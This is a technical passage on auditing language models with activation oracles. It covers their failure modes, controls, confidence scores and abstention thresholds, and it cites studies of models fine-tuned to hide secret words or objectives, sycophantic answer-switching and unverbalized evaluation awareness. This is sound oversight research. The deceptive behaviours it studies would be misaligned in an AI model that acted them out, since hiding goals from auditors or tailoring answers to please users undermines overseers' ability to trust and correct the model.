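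Jakkli and colleagues probed the oracle 77 times on 33 pieces of reasoning from geometry, physics, logic and other fields. A judge model classified 49.4% of the replies as vague or generic. A typical reply was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any mathematics problem.

A vague reply is presented as a finding about the target, so it is not an abstention. A tester who counts it as an abstention will make the reader look cautious, and one who counts it as an answer will often mark it correct. Vague replies therefore need their own category. A simple test for vagueness is whether the same sentence would fit most other activations in the set.

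Jakkli and colleagues did give the oracle a way to abstain, with questions of the form "Is the model uncertain about something? If yes, what? If no, say not sure". The wording is awkward because it calls for the same reply when the target is not uncertain and when the oracle can't tell. In one case the oracle answered, "The assistant is not sure if it is missing any information." A scoring program that searches for "not sure" would count this as abstention, but the oracle is making a claim about the target's state of mind.

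When the oracle gave specifics, it often described the right kind of problem but the wrong objects. While the target was working on a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the target lacked the number of fish caught on the first day and was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. On a problem about arranging plates, it described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". These replies would make sense if the activations had conveyed only "word problem about counting" and the oracle had filled in the rest from typical exercises. An improved training recipe from Bauer and colleagues reduces but doesn't eliminate such inventions.

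Stock answers are easier to spot because they recur. Jakkli and colleagues had the target answer arithmetic problems without written reasoning and asked the oracle which number the target would output next.

| Correct result | Oracle's reply when asked if the target is about to produce a number | Oracle's reply when asked what the target plans to answer |
|---|---|---|
| −8369 | 10 | 12 |
| 909 | 10 | 12 |
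| 2408 | 10 | 123456789 |
| 138 | 10 | – |

The oracle gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1. For the long expressions, the target may not have worked out the result before it started to write, in which case "unknown" would have been the right reply. The target surely had the answer to 1 + 1, so there the oracle failed to extract information that was present. The reply "10" is the same in both situations, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Jakkli and colleagues add that the correct number might have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but they didn't check this.

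A stock answer can also be right by accident and inflate a score. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a check on targets that each hide one word, which counts how often each word appears in the descriptions of every target. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of targets that hid a different word. But for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of such descriptions, which explains why the reader had seemed so good at the target that hid "book".

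### When a default "No" hides a signal

A model is sycophantic when it adjusts its answer to please the user. To test whether an oracle can detect this, Jakkli and colleagues used prompts where a hint about the user's preference makes Qwen switch from answer A to answer B. In its reasoning, Qwen then justifies B without mentioning the user. The oracle read Qwen's activations and answered questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

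To judge such answers without relying on the printed word, a tester can give each case a score $s$, the oracle's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". A logit is the raw number that a model assigns to a possible next token before it converts these numbers to probabilities. The AUC, short for area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, with ties counting half:

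$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every sycophantic case outranks every other case.

Suppose two sycophantic cases score −1 and −3, and two ordinary cases score −2 and −4. Every score is negative, so the oracle prints "No" four times and its accuracy is 50%. The scores still contain information about which cases are sycophantic, because the sycophantic case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. If the tester moves the cutoff from the default of 0 to −1.5, the oracle gets three of the four cases right.

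Bauer and colleagues saw this pattern in their sycophancy test, where accuracy was 50% but the AUC was 0.83, and found that Qwen-based oracles often default to "No" on other questions too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, they also report that small wording changes, such as asking whether a response is "somewhat" sycophantic, can easily move accuracy by 20 percentage points while the AUC stays fairly stable. They conclude that the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues were largely an artifact of poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's stated answers and its evidence.

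That explanation doesn't fully fit, because a default "No" can't lower an AUC, and Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC for sycophancy of 0.60 with activations from the target's whole reply. A small sample is a likelier reason for the gap. They describe ten prompts with the hint and ten without. With that few cases, an AUC of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.85 by a standard approximation, so both results could be true of the same oracle.

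The reply from Bauer and colleagues supports the claim that the oracle has some usable evidence on a yes-or-no question. To use that evidence, an auditor still needs labelled cases to choose a cutoff, and a "No" from an uncorrected oracle shouldn't reassure anyone that a model isn't sycophantic. The AUC of 0.83 also doesn't show where the evidence came from, since the oracle might have reached that score by recovering the target's written reasoning.

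Comparing the "yes" and "no" logits also doesn't help with open questions, such as which number the target will produce or what detail is missing, because these have no such pair of logits. The oracle doesn't always default to "No" either. In the missing-information test, it wrongly reported a gap 59% of the time. Most importantly for abstention, AUC is calculated only on cases whose correct label is "yes" or "no". This leaves out cases where the activations contain no answer, even though the oracle produces a score for those too.

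### Three controls that separate the failures

**No activations.** The tester asks the reader the same question without injecting any activations. If its answers stay the same, they come from the question and the reader's weights. Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about topics that Chinese models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Across three topics, the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. The numbers are small, but the successes with activations clearly aren't evidence that the oracle read them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends this control as a standard part of evaluating oracles.

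Removing the activations can also show that scoring is generous. In Li and colleagues' tests, the untrained Patchscopes method produced one output for each of the reader's 32 layers and got credit if any was right. It named the favorite board game in shuffled PersonaQA 27% of the time, while a plain model with 32 attempts and no activations did so 19% of the time.

This control misses one kind of answer from memory. In PersonaQA, the question doesn't name the person, so a reader without activations can't infer "Pakistan". With activations, it recovers the name and then answers from memory.

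The text-only comparison gives a plain copy of the model the target's text and the question. If the copy does as well as the reader, text inversion is enough to explain the reader's score. The text has to include everything that could have influenced the activation. In the backtracking task, a language model got 0 of 181 cases right from the words at the tested position, but 51 when it also had the user's prompt. If the target is fine-tuned, the comparison model should be the original, which wasn't trained on the target's secret.

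Bauer and colleagues tried a stricter version early in their project. They trained a second model on the same task but gave it the text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider the run too uncertain to be strong evidence. They add that even if the match were confirmed, oracles would still have some uses, such as checking whether one particular activation contains a piece of information.

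A swapped-activation test keeps the question fixed but takes the activations from a different source. The most informative swap runs the same text through targets that have learned different facts, so any difference in the answers can't come from the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, three targets with different secret words processed the same message, and the reader named each target's own word at 12% to 25% of positions. The tester should also count how often each word appears for the other two targets, in case one of the words is a stock answer like "book".

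Another version keeps the words at the tested position and changes the earlier context, as in the missing-information test. Bauer and colleagues include such a test in their benchmark for oracles. In both versions, the tester should score each reply against both sources, because the new activation may hold its own valid answer.

| Where the answer comes from | No activations | Text only | Same text, different target |
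|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's knowledge of a topic named in the question | Answer usually stays | Plain model usually gives the same answer | Answer stays |
| Stock answer | Answer usually stays | Plain model may answer correctly | Answer stays |
| Text inversion, including facts the reader recalls about a recovered name | Answer is lost | Plain model gives the same answer | Answer stays |
| Something specific to the target's state | Answer is lost | Plain model can't give it | Answer changes to fit the new target |

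## Getting a confidence score from a reader

Running a reader without activations, or with another target's activations, shows where its answers come from across a set of items. To decide whether to abstain on a single reply, an auditor needs a confidence score for that reply. The simplest abstaining reader computes this score, gives its answer if the score is above a cut-off, and otherwise returns "unknown". A cut-off helps only if right answers usually score higher than wrong ones.

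In the first study of confidence for activation oracles, Torrielli and colleagues compared five such scores on the secret-word game. They used oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, all trained with the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. They computed each score on all 6,000 samples per oracle. In every sample, the oracle receives the activations of the message's last ten tokens at one layer.

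### Five ways to score an answer

The cheapest score is the probability of the answer. The oracle writes its most likely reply, and the program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer word $\hat a$:

$$c_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t \in \hat a} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

If "moon" is one token and the oracle gives it a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.4. This score tends to be too low, because the oracle could also have written "Moon" or "the moon", and some of the probability goes to those forms.

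Agreement avoids that problem by counting answers instead of strings. The oracle answers the same question $k = 20$ times with some randomness, the program reduces each reply to one word, and the score is the share of the most common word:

$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf 1[\hat a_i = \hat a], \qquad \hat a = \text{the most common of } \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_k.$$

Torrielli and colleagues call this the bootstrap. The score depends on the sampling temperature $T$, which controls how much the replies vary. At a very low temperature, the oracle repeats its most likely reply, so the score is close to 1 whether or not the reply is right.

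The third method is to ask. After the oracle has answered, a second message says "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" If the oracle writes the number $n$, the score is

$$c_{\text{written}} = \frac{n}{100}.$$

The fourth method puts the same question but doesn't let the oracle write freely. There are five permitted replies: very low, low, medium, high and very high. The program computes the log probability $\ell_j$ of each label and turns the five values into shares that add up to 1. The main version of the score is the share of "very high":

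$$c_{\text{label}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{very high}}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Forced choice needs a list $W$ of possible answers, here the 20 secret words. The program inserts each word $w$ as the oracle's answer, computes its probability $P(w)$ as the product of its token probabilities, and divides by the total for the list:

$$c_{\text{forced}} = \frac{P(\hat a)}{\sum_{w \in W} P(w)}, \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_{w \in W} P(w).$$

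Unlike the written number and the label score, forced choice also replaces the oracle's answer with the most probable word on the list.

### Calibration error and AUROC

A score is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins of equal width by their confidence. In each bin $b$, they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin. The result is the expected calibration error:

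$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the sycophancy test. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an oracle gives two right answers and two wrong ones.

| | Confidence in the right answers | Confidence in the wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
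|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 95%, 95% | 85%, 85% | 0.45 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since half of its 50% answers are right, but it can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. Score B is badly overconfident about the wrong answers, but a cut-off at 90% removes both of them and keeps both right ones. With a few labelled examples, an auditor could also correct score B by mapping 95% to 100% and 85% to 0%. No mapping can separate right answers from wrong ones using score A, because all four answers have the same score.

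AUROC therefore matters more than calibration when a reader abstains by threshold. Calibration matters when someone has to treat the confidence score as a probability, for instance to weigh the harm of a false alarm.

### What the comparison found

Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, then AUROC. Agreement is at temperature 1.0.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
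| Answer probability | 41% / 0.26 / 0.84 | 23% / 0.13 / 0.84 | 22% / 0.04 / 0.67 | 43% / 0.15 / 0.91 |
| Agreement | 40% / 0.06 / 0.83 | 23% / 0.15 / 0.85 | 22% / 0.18 / 0.72 | 43% / 0.13 / 0.89 |
| Written number | 41% / 0.58 / 0.52 | 23% / 0.75 / 0.40 | 22% / 0.78 / 0.50 | 43% / 0.56 / 0.53 |
| Label score | 41% / 0.43 / 0.81 | 23% / 0.07 / 0.78 | 22% / 0.18 / 0.64 | 43% / 0.09 / 0.81 |
| Forced choice | 65% / 0.08 / 0.94 | 53% / 0.08 / 0.94 | 59% / 0.09 / 0.92 | 55% / 0.13 / 0.96 |

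Forced choice has the highest accuracy and AUROC on every oracle, and the written number has the lowest AUROC. Both results held when Torrielli and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of the secret words, so a few easy words probably didn't produce them. If an auditor keeps only the more confident half of the forced-choice answers, at least 90% of those are correct on each of the four oracles.

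Forced choice has a calibration error of at most 0.13 on every oracle, though it never has the lowest error. The label score is the best calibrated score on the two 27-billion-parameter oracles but is badly calibrated on Qwen3-8B. An auditor with a new oracle and no labelled data can't know whether the label score will be well calibrated on it.

Bauer and colleagues report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that agreement between replies also works as a filter. Their oracle named the secret word in 46.6% of samples. When they kept only the samples where at least eight of ten replies agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right. That rule kept 19.4% of the samples, so the gain depends heavily on where the auditor puts the cut-off.

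### Why a list of candidates helps

Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.60, "moon" 0.20, the other 19 candidates 0.05 in total, and all remaining replies 0.15. In free text it answers "secret", a word it has taken from the question. Forced choice allows only the 20 candidates, which include "moon" but not "secret", so the oracle answers "moon" with a confidence of 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%.

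This effect, known as surface form competition, explains most of the gain. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", and Qwen3.6-27B often wrote nothing. On the same samples, forced choice found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick from the list.

Sampling more replies doesn't fully recover this information. In 44% to 64% of samples, none of the twenty replies named the secret word, but forced choice found it in about a quarter of these cases. An oracle can therefore have usable evidence for an answer it almost never writes.

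An earlier multiple-choice test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* suggested the same. The oracle chose the right explanation for a change in the target's reasoning in 66% of cases, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the text. But the test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

### Why the written number doesn't

The oracles almost always wrote a high confidence score. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, so its AUROC is exactly 0.50. Qwen3.6-27B's oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one pair of samples from a target hiding "blue", it wrote 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, whose agreement scores were 75% and 10% respectively.

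Torrielli and colleagues suspect that oracles inherit from chat models a habit of stating high confidence whether or not they are right. The label score, which uses the same question, supports this explanation. "Very high" is again the most likely label on nearly every sample, but its probability varies with correctness enough to give an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.81. The oracle's output probabilities thus contain information about its reliability that its written reply leaves out.

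### Choosing a score

The recommendation depends on whether the auditor can list the possible answers and whether labelled examples are available.

| | No labelled data | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate list | Forced choice | Forced choice |
| Free text only | Agreement at temperature 1.0 | Agreement at a tuned temperature, or answer probability after rescaling |

The auditor tunes the temperature on a few targets with known secrets, picking the value at which average agreement equals accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues found that five labelled words were enough, although the benefit varies. On Gemma-3-27B, tuning lowered the calibration error on the remaining words from 0.135 to 0.124. On Qwen3-8B, the error on the remaining words was 0.075 after tuning, while the default temperature gave 0.057 on the full set. Ten replies give most of the benefit of twenty.

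Rescaling means fitting a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. It needs more labels than tuning does, but answer probability then requires one run of the oracle instead of ten or twenty. On Qwen3-8B, rescaling helped much less with secret words that were not in the fitting data. A standard two-parameter rescaling cut the calibration error of answer probability from 0.26 to 0.02 when the fitting and test data contained the same words. When it was fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten, that error only fell from 0.17 to 0.13, and the calibration error of agreement rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

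An auditor examining a new model is in the second situation, since the model's secret won't be among the labelled ones. The easier split can even make a worthless score look good. On that split, rescaling reduced the written number's error to 0.01 by assigning nearly every answer the average accuracy.

The "free text" results also depend partly on the candidate list. To reduce a reply to one word, the program searches it for the 20 secret words and takes the first it finds. If it finds none, it takes the reply's first word. An auditor without a list would need another way to extract "moon" from "The hidden word seems to be moon". For questions about goals or beliefs, the replies are whole sentences, so measuring agreement also requires judging which ones mean the same thing.

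Someone looking for an unknown hidden objective has neither a list nor labels. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the most important case for auditing and advise using the score to decide which answers to check first. Answer probability and agreement both suit this use, each with an AUROC of at least 0.67 on every oracle.

### Wrong answers are not the same as empty activations

Every target in the game hides a word, so the AUROC values measure only how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones when the information is present. An abstaining reader also has to separate right answers from the answers it gives when the information is absent, and a score with a high AUROC in the game can still fail at this.

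If the oracle from the earlier example reads activations from a model with no secret, it might assign 0.97 to "secret", 0.004 to "moon" and 0.001 to the other 19 words together. Forced choice would again return "moon" with 80% confidence, because 0.004 / 0.005 equals 0.20 / 0.25. The division hides the fall in the list's total probability from 0.25 to 0.005. That total can't replace the score on its own, because it can also be low when a secret exists, as suggested by the many samples in which no free-text reply named the secret word.

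Agreement has a different weakness. It measures how concentrated a reader's answers are, and they can be concentrated even when they don't depend on the activation. A reader that spreads its probability over many answers when the activation is empty will correctly get a low score. But the oracles that answered "10" to every arithmetic question, or "No" to every question about sycophancy, would probably give the same answer each time they were asked and so get a high score. The same is true of an oracle that repeats a vague sentence.

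Torrielli and colleagues give a baseline for missing activations. Without activations, the oracle's input is identical for all 20 words, so it can't be right more than one time in twenty, though its confidence can still be high.

The same gap affects the choice between "evaluation" and "deployment" in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. The experimenters ask the question with the options in both orders and average the difference between the two logits. This cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but not a fixed preference for one of the words. There is also no third option for a target that has formed no belief.

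### Adding a "none of these" option

Results from ordinary question answering suggest that adding "none of these" to the list of options often fails to make a model abstain. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions, and that the model seemed strongly biased against the new option. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B got only 3.2% of multi-step questions right in a similar test and tended to choose well-known names. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), which covers questions about videos, removing the correct option hardly lowered the models' confidence in the option they chose.

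*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports more mixed results. When the list had no correct choice and no way to decline, mean confidence ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 across models and datasets. When the list included "none of the above" and the other options were random, the models chose it at least 93% of the time. When the other options were plausible wrong answers to the question, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, but only 7% to 37% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

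An activation oracle has a further problem, because its training left replies like "none" with almost no probability. Comparing the probability of "none" with and without activations would correct for this. The comparison might still fail for the same reason the court cases were hard. The 20 secret words are all equally plausible answers to "What is the secret word?", so there is no way to tell from the list alone that they are all wrong.

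### An experiment with empty targets

To fill the gap, a tester could rerun the comparison with targets that hide nothing. These should include the original chat model and, because the oracle might recognize that model, control copies fine-tuned on similar word games in which the model names the word openly. Training these copies takes little compute, since Torrielli and colleagues needed about two hours on one GPU for each of their secret-word copies. A third group of targets should hide a word that is not on the candidate list.

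Each target contributes 300 samples, from 100 messages and 3 questions. All targets receive the same messages, as in the missing-information test with identical words, so the text can't reveal which of them has a secret. For each of the five scores, the tester would then report two AUROC values: one for right answers against wrong answers, and one for right answers against answers from empty targets. A useful addition would be a sixth score, modelled on pointwise usable information:

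$$c_{\text{gain}} = \log P(\hat a \mid v, q) - \log P(\hat a \mid q).$$

Here $v$ is the activations and $q$ is the question. A stock answer is about as probable without the activations as with them, so its gain should be close to zero even if its agreement is perfect.

Two partial versions of the test need no new targets. The tester can delete the true word from each forced-choice list and recompute the confidence over the other 19 to see what happens when the list is incomplete. The tester can also take activations from a layer where the oracle fails. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy is at chance level before layer 28 of 64, even though the oracle's training included activations from layer 16. This oracle can't read the word from the early activations, whether or not they contain it, so a good confidence score should be low there.

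### Signals of unanswerability inside a model

All five scores use the oracle's output. One could also look for a sign of missing information in the oracle's own activations, as researchers have done with ordinary language models.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave two chat models a passage and a question that the passage may or may not answer. At each of many layers and token positions, they subtracted the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They then added each resulting vector to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". With that vector $v^*$, the score for a new question is the projection of its activation $h$:

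$$s = \frac{h \cdot v^*}{\lVert v^* \rVert}.$$

On the dataset that supplied the direction, this score reached an average F1 of about 83%, where F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. A trained classifier did slightly better, at about 87%. On new datasets, the classifier's detection rate for unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30%, compared with 7% for the direction, though the best cut-off still differed between datasets.

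It performed worse on questions with a false premise, with an F1 of 59% to 62% even after Lavi and colleagues reset the cut-off. This is a concern for auditors, because "What is this model's hidden goal?" has a false premise if the model has no hidden goal.

A model's internal representation of whether a problem is solvable can differ from its stated answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied seven models on mathematics problems, many of which lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. One linear probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87. Another predicted whether the model would call it solvable, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.94. The two probes used clearly different directions. Adding a hint about unsolvable problems to the prompt mainly changed the second probe's prediction. For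 Gemma-4-31B under the stronger hint, only the second probe's prediction changed in 55% of cases, and only the first's changed in 8%.

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found a similar gap in models that watch simulated physics videos, some of which hide the outcome or stop before it. Probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on one type of missing evidence and tested on another, had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen with the test labels. More important for abstention, the average results changed little when the researchers used only the unanswerable videos for which the model had made up an answer.

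In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied a small Gemma chat model's answers to questions about films, songs, cities and athletes. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, although the model had answered in both cases. The same feature also responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown".

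For an activation reader, the analogous score would come from its internal state just before it answers. A tester would run the reader on items built so that the answer is known to be present or absent, compute the direction between the two groups of states, and project each new state onto it. The labels should come from how the items were built, not from the reader's replies. Otherwise the probe may learn how the reader talks, as the second probe of Xiros and colleagues was designed to do. This approach may work because a reader's activations can contain more than its answer. Bersia and Gaintseva found hidden words in the internal states of oracles that failed to name them.

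Still, the ordinary models had to judge a passage, a problem or a video, whereas a reader has to judge an injected vector. The reader was not trained on cases where the answer was missing, so it may never have formed a comparable signal. The signal could also reflect what the reader knows instead of what the target knows. Ferrando and colleagues found features that show whether a model recognizes a name. If a reader recovers "Mohammad Aziz" from the activations and has its own associations with the name, such a feature in the reader may indicate that the answer is known, even though the target has never learned where he comes from.

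## Setting the threshold for abstaining

To make a reader abstain based on a confidence score, somebody has to choose a cut-off below which the reader withholds its answer. A cut-off that is too low lets false answers through, while one that is too high also withholds correct answers. The theory of how to make this choice is called selective classification. Researchers developed it for ordinary classifiers, such as programs that label photographs, long before activation readers existed.

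Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a classifier that can abstain as a pair of functions. The first, $f$, produces an answer for every item $x$, which here means a set of activations and a question. The second, the selection function $g$, determines whether the user sees that answer:

$$g_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta, \\ 0 \text{ ("unknown")} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

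Here $\kappa(x)$ is the confidence score and $\theta$ is the cut-off. Two numbers describe the result, the answer rate $\phi$ and the selective error $R$:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\, g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A reader that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 20 of them wrong has an answer rate of 20% and a selective error of 10%.

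Either number can mislead on its own, and so can a single score that combines them. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and about 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. Neither comparison shows which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at the same answer rate.

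### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when $1-p < c$, or

$$p > 1 - c.$$

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If following up a false lead takes an auditor ten hours, and investigating without the reader takes two hours more than following up a correct lead, then $c = 0.2$ and the reader should answer only when $p$ is above 80%. If investigating without the reader takes five hours more, the cut-off falls to 50%.

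The rule doesn't require an exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with $c = 0.2$ it makes no difference whether $p$ is 88% or 96%. But the estimate does have to be on the correct side of the cut-off, and for an activation reader it must include the chance that there is no answer to find. Any substantive answer to an absent-information item is wrong, so

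$$p = P(\text{present} \mid \text{score}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{present, score}).$$

Suppose that half of the answers with a certain score come from targets that hide nothing, and the other half, from targets that hide a word, are right 94% of the time. Then $p$ is 47%. An auditor who set $p$ to 94% based on the secret-word game, where every target hides a word, would accept answers that Chow's rule rejects.

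*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An activation reader could use a stricter threshold for words it gives too often, such as "book", which came up for many targets that hid something else.

Costs are often hard to put into numbers, so a user can instead set a maximum selective error and seek the highest answer rate, or set a minimum answer rate and seek the lowest selective error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which is to answer the items whose expected error is below some cut-off. The score therefore only has to rank items by expected error.

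A limit on selective error applies to the average, so it can let very doubtful answers through. If 90 answers each have a 1% chance of being wrong and ten have a 40% chance, the expected selective error is 4.9%, and a 5% limit would allow all 100. An auditor who will act on individual answers may prefer to limit the chance of error for each one, as Chow's rule does.

### The agreement filter and the risk-coverage curve

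The agreement filter in *Building Better Activation Oracles* is a selection function with a cut-off of 0.8, since it keeps an answer if at least eight of ten replies agree. It raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% and kept 19.4% of items. If the most common reply is right as often as an unfiltered one, the counts for 1,000 items are roughly as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
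| Answer given | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Answer withheld | 283 | 523 | 806 |
| Total | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

The filter removes 98% of the wrong answers, but it also withholds 283 of the 466 right ones (61%). Under Chow's costs, the filter is better than answering everything if $c$ is below 0.65, because 65% of the withheld answers were wrong. It is better than never answering if $c$ is above 0.057, because 5.7% of the answers given were wrong. Within that range, another cut-off may be better still.

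Lowering the cut-off raises the answer rate. Plotting the selective error against the answer rate at each cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve, where "risk" is the selective error and "coverage" is the answer rate. The published figures give two points on this oracle's curve, an error of 5.7% at an answer rate of 19.4% and an error of 53.4% when it answers everything.

Two hypothetical scores show how good the first point is. A score unrelated to correctness would leave the error at 53.4% at every answer rate, so about 104 of the 194 answers would be wrong instead of 11. A perfect score would rank all 466 right answers first, so the error would stay at zero up to an answer rate of 46.6% and then rise to 53.4% at an answer rate of 100%.

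The area under the curve averages the error over all answer rates, and lower is better. It is 0.534 for the unrelated score and 0.178 for the perfect one. Even perfect ranking can't bring it to zero, because changing the cut-off doesn't correct the oracle's wrong answers. An auditor may never use some of these answer rates, so the error at the intended rate matters more than the area.

With ten replies, agreement can take at most ten values, which limits the choice of cut-offs. Franc and colleagues' optimal rule reaches acceptance rates between those the cut-offs allow by accepting a random share of the items exactly at the cut-off. An auditor who doesn't want chance to determine which models get flagged can sample more replies instead.

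### Proving a bound on selective error

The observed error of 5.7% comes from a sample, and the true rate could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure picks a cut-off on a calibration set, a collection of labelled items held back for this purpose, so that the true selective error stays below a target with high probability. The user supplies the target error $r^*$ and an accepted chance of failure $\delta$. With $m$ labelled items, the procedure works as follows:

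1. Sort the items by confidence and set the cut-off at the middle one.
2. Count the answers at or above the cut-off, $n$, and the wrong ones among them, $e$.
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error from $n$ and $e$.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the cut-off to answer more items. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Halve the remaining range and repeat, for $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps in total.

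The bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer wrong answers among $n$ if the true error is $b$. It falls as $b$ rises, and the solution is the value of $b$ at which a result this good would rarely happen by chance. With no wrong answers and only one cut-off to test, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta$. Showing with 95% confidence that the error is below 5% then takes 59 answers, all of them correct.

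Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ corrects for trying several cut-offs, since each one is another chance to get a good result by luck. The proof treats each cut-off as fixed, although the search chooses it after seeing earlier results. A stricter method is to list a few cut-offs beforehand and divide $\delta$ by the number listed. This is easy when the score is agreement over ten replies, because it has only ten possible cut-offs.

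Suppose the agreement filter's figures came from 1,000 independent items, with 194 answers, 11 of them wrong. If the tester planned to use only the 0.8 cut-off, the upper bound on the error rate is 9.2% at 95% confidence. If 0.8 was one of ten cut-offs, the bound is 11.4%. The same data would therefore meet a 10% target in the first case but not in the second.

The number of items matters even more. The table gives ordinary two-sided 95% intervals for the selective error at a single, preselected cut-off.

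| Assumed number of items | Answers given | Wrong answers | 95% interval for selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 1 | 0.1% to 26% |
| 1,000 | 194 | 11 | 2.9% to 9.9% |
| 6,000 | 1,164 | 66 | 4.4% to 7.2% |

These intervals are still too narrow if many items come from the same target. In Torrielli and colleagues' agreement results for Qwen3-8B, the oracle named "moon" in 83% of samples from the target that hid it, but named "rock" in only 12% of samples from its target. The overall accuracy of 40% would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point if all 6,000 samples were independent, but the margin is about 10 points when the 20 words are treated as the sample.

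A tester who wants the bound to hold for new secrets should count targets instead of samples. With one item per target and an answer rate of 19.4%, getting 59 answers takes about 304 targets. The bound also holds only if new items come from the same source as the calibration set. Conformal methods rely on a slightly weaker form of this assumption.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They set $\delta$ to 0.001 and used about 5,000 images to choose the cut-off and another 5,000 to check it. Without abstaining, the network was wrong 6.5% of the time.

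| Target error | Proven bound | Error on the check images | Answer rate on the check images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

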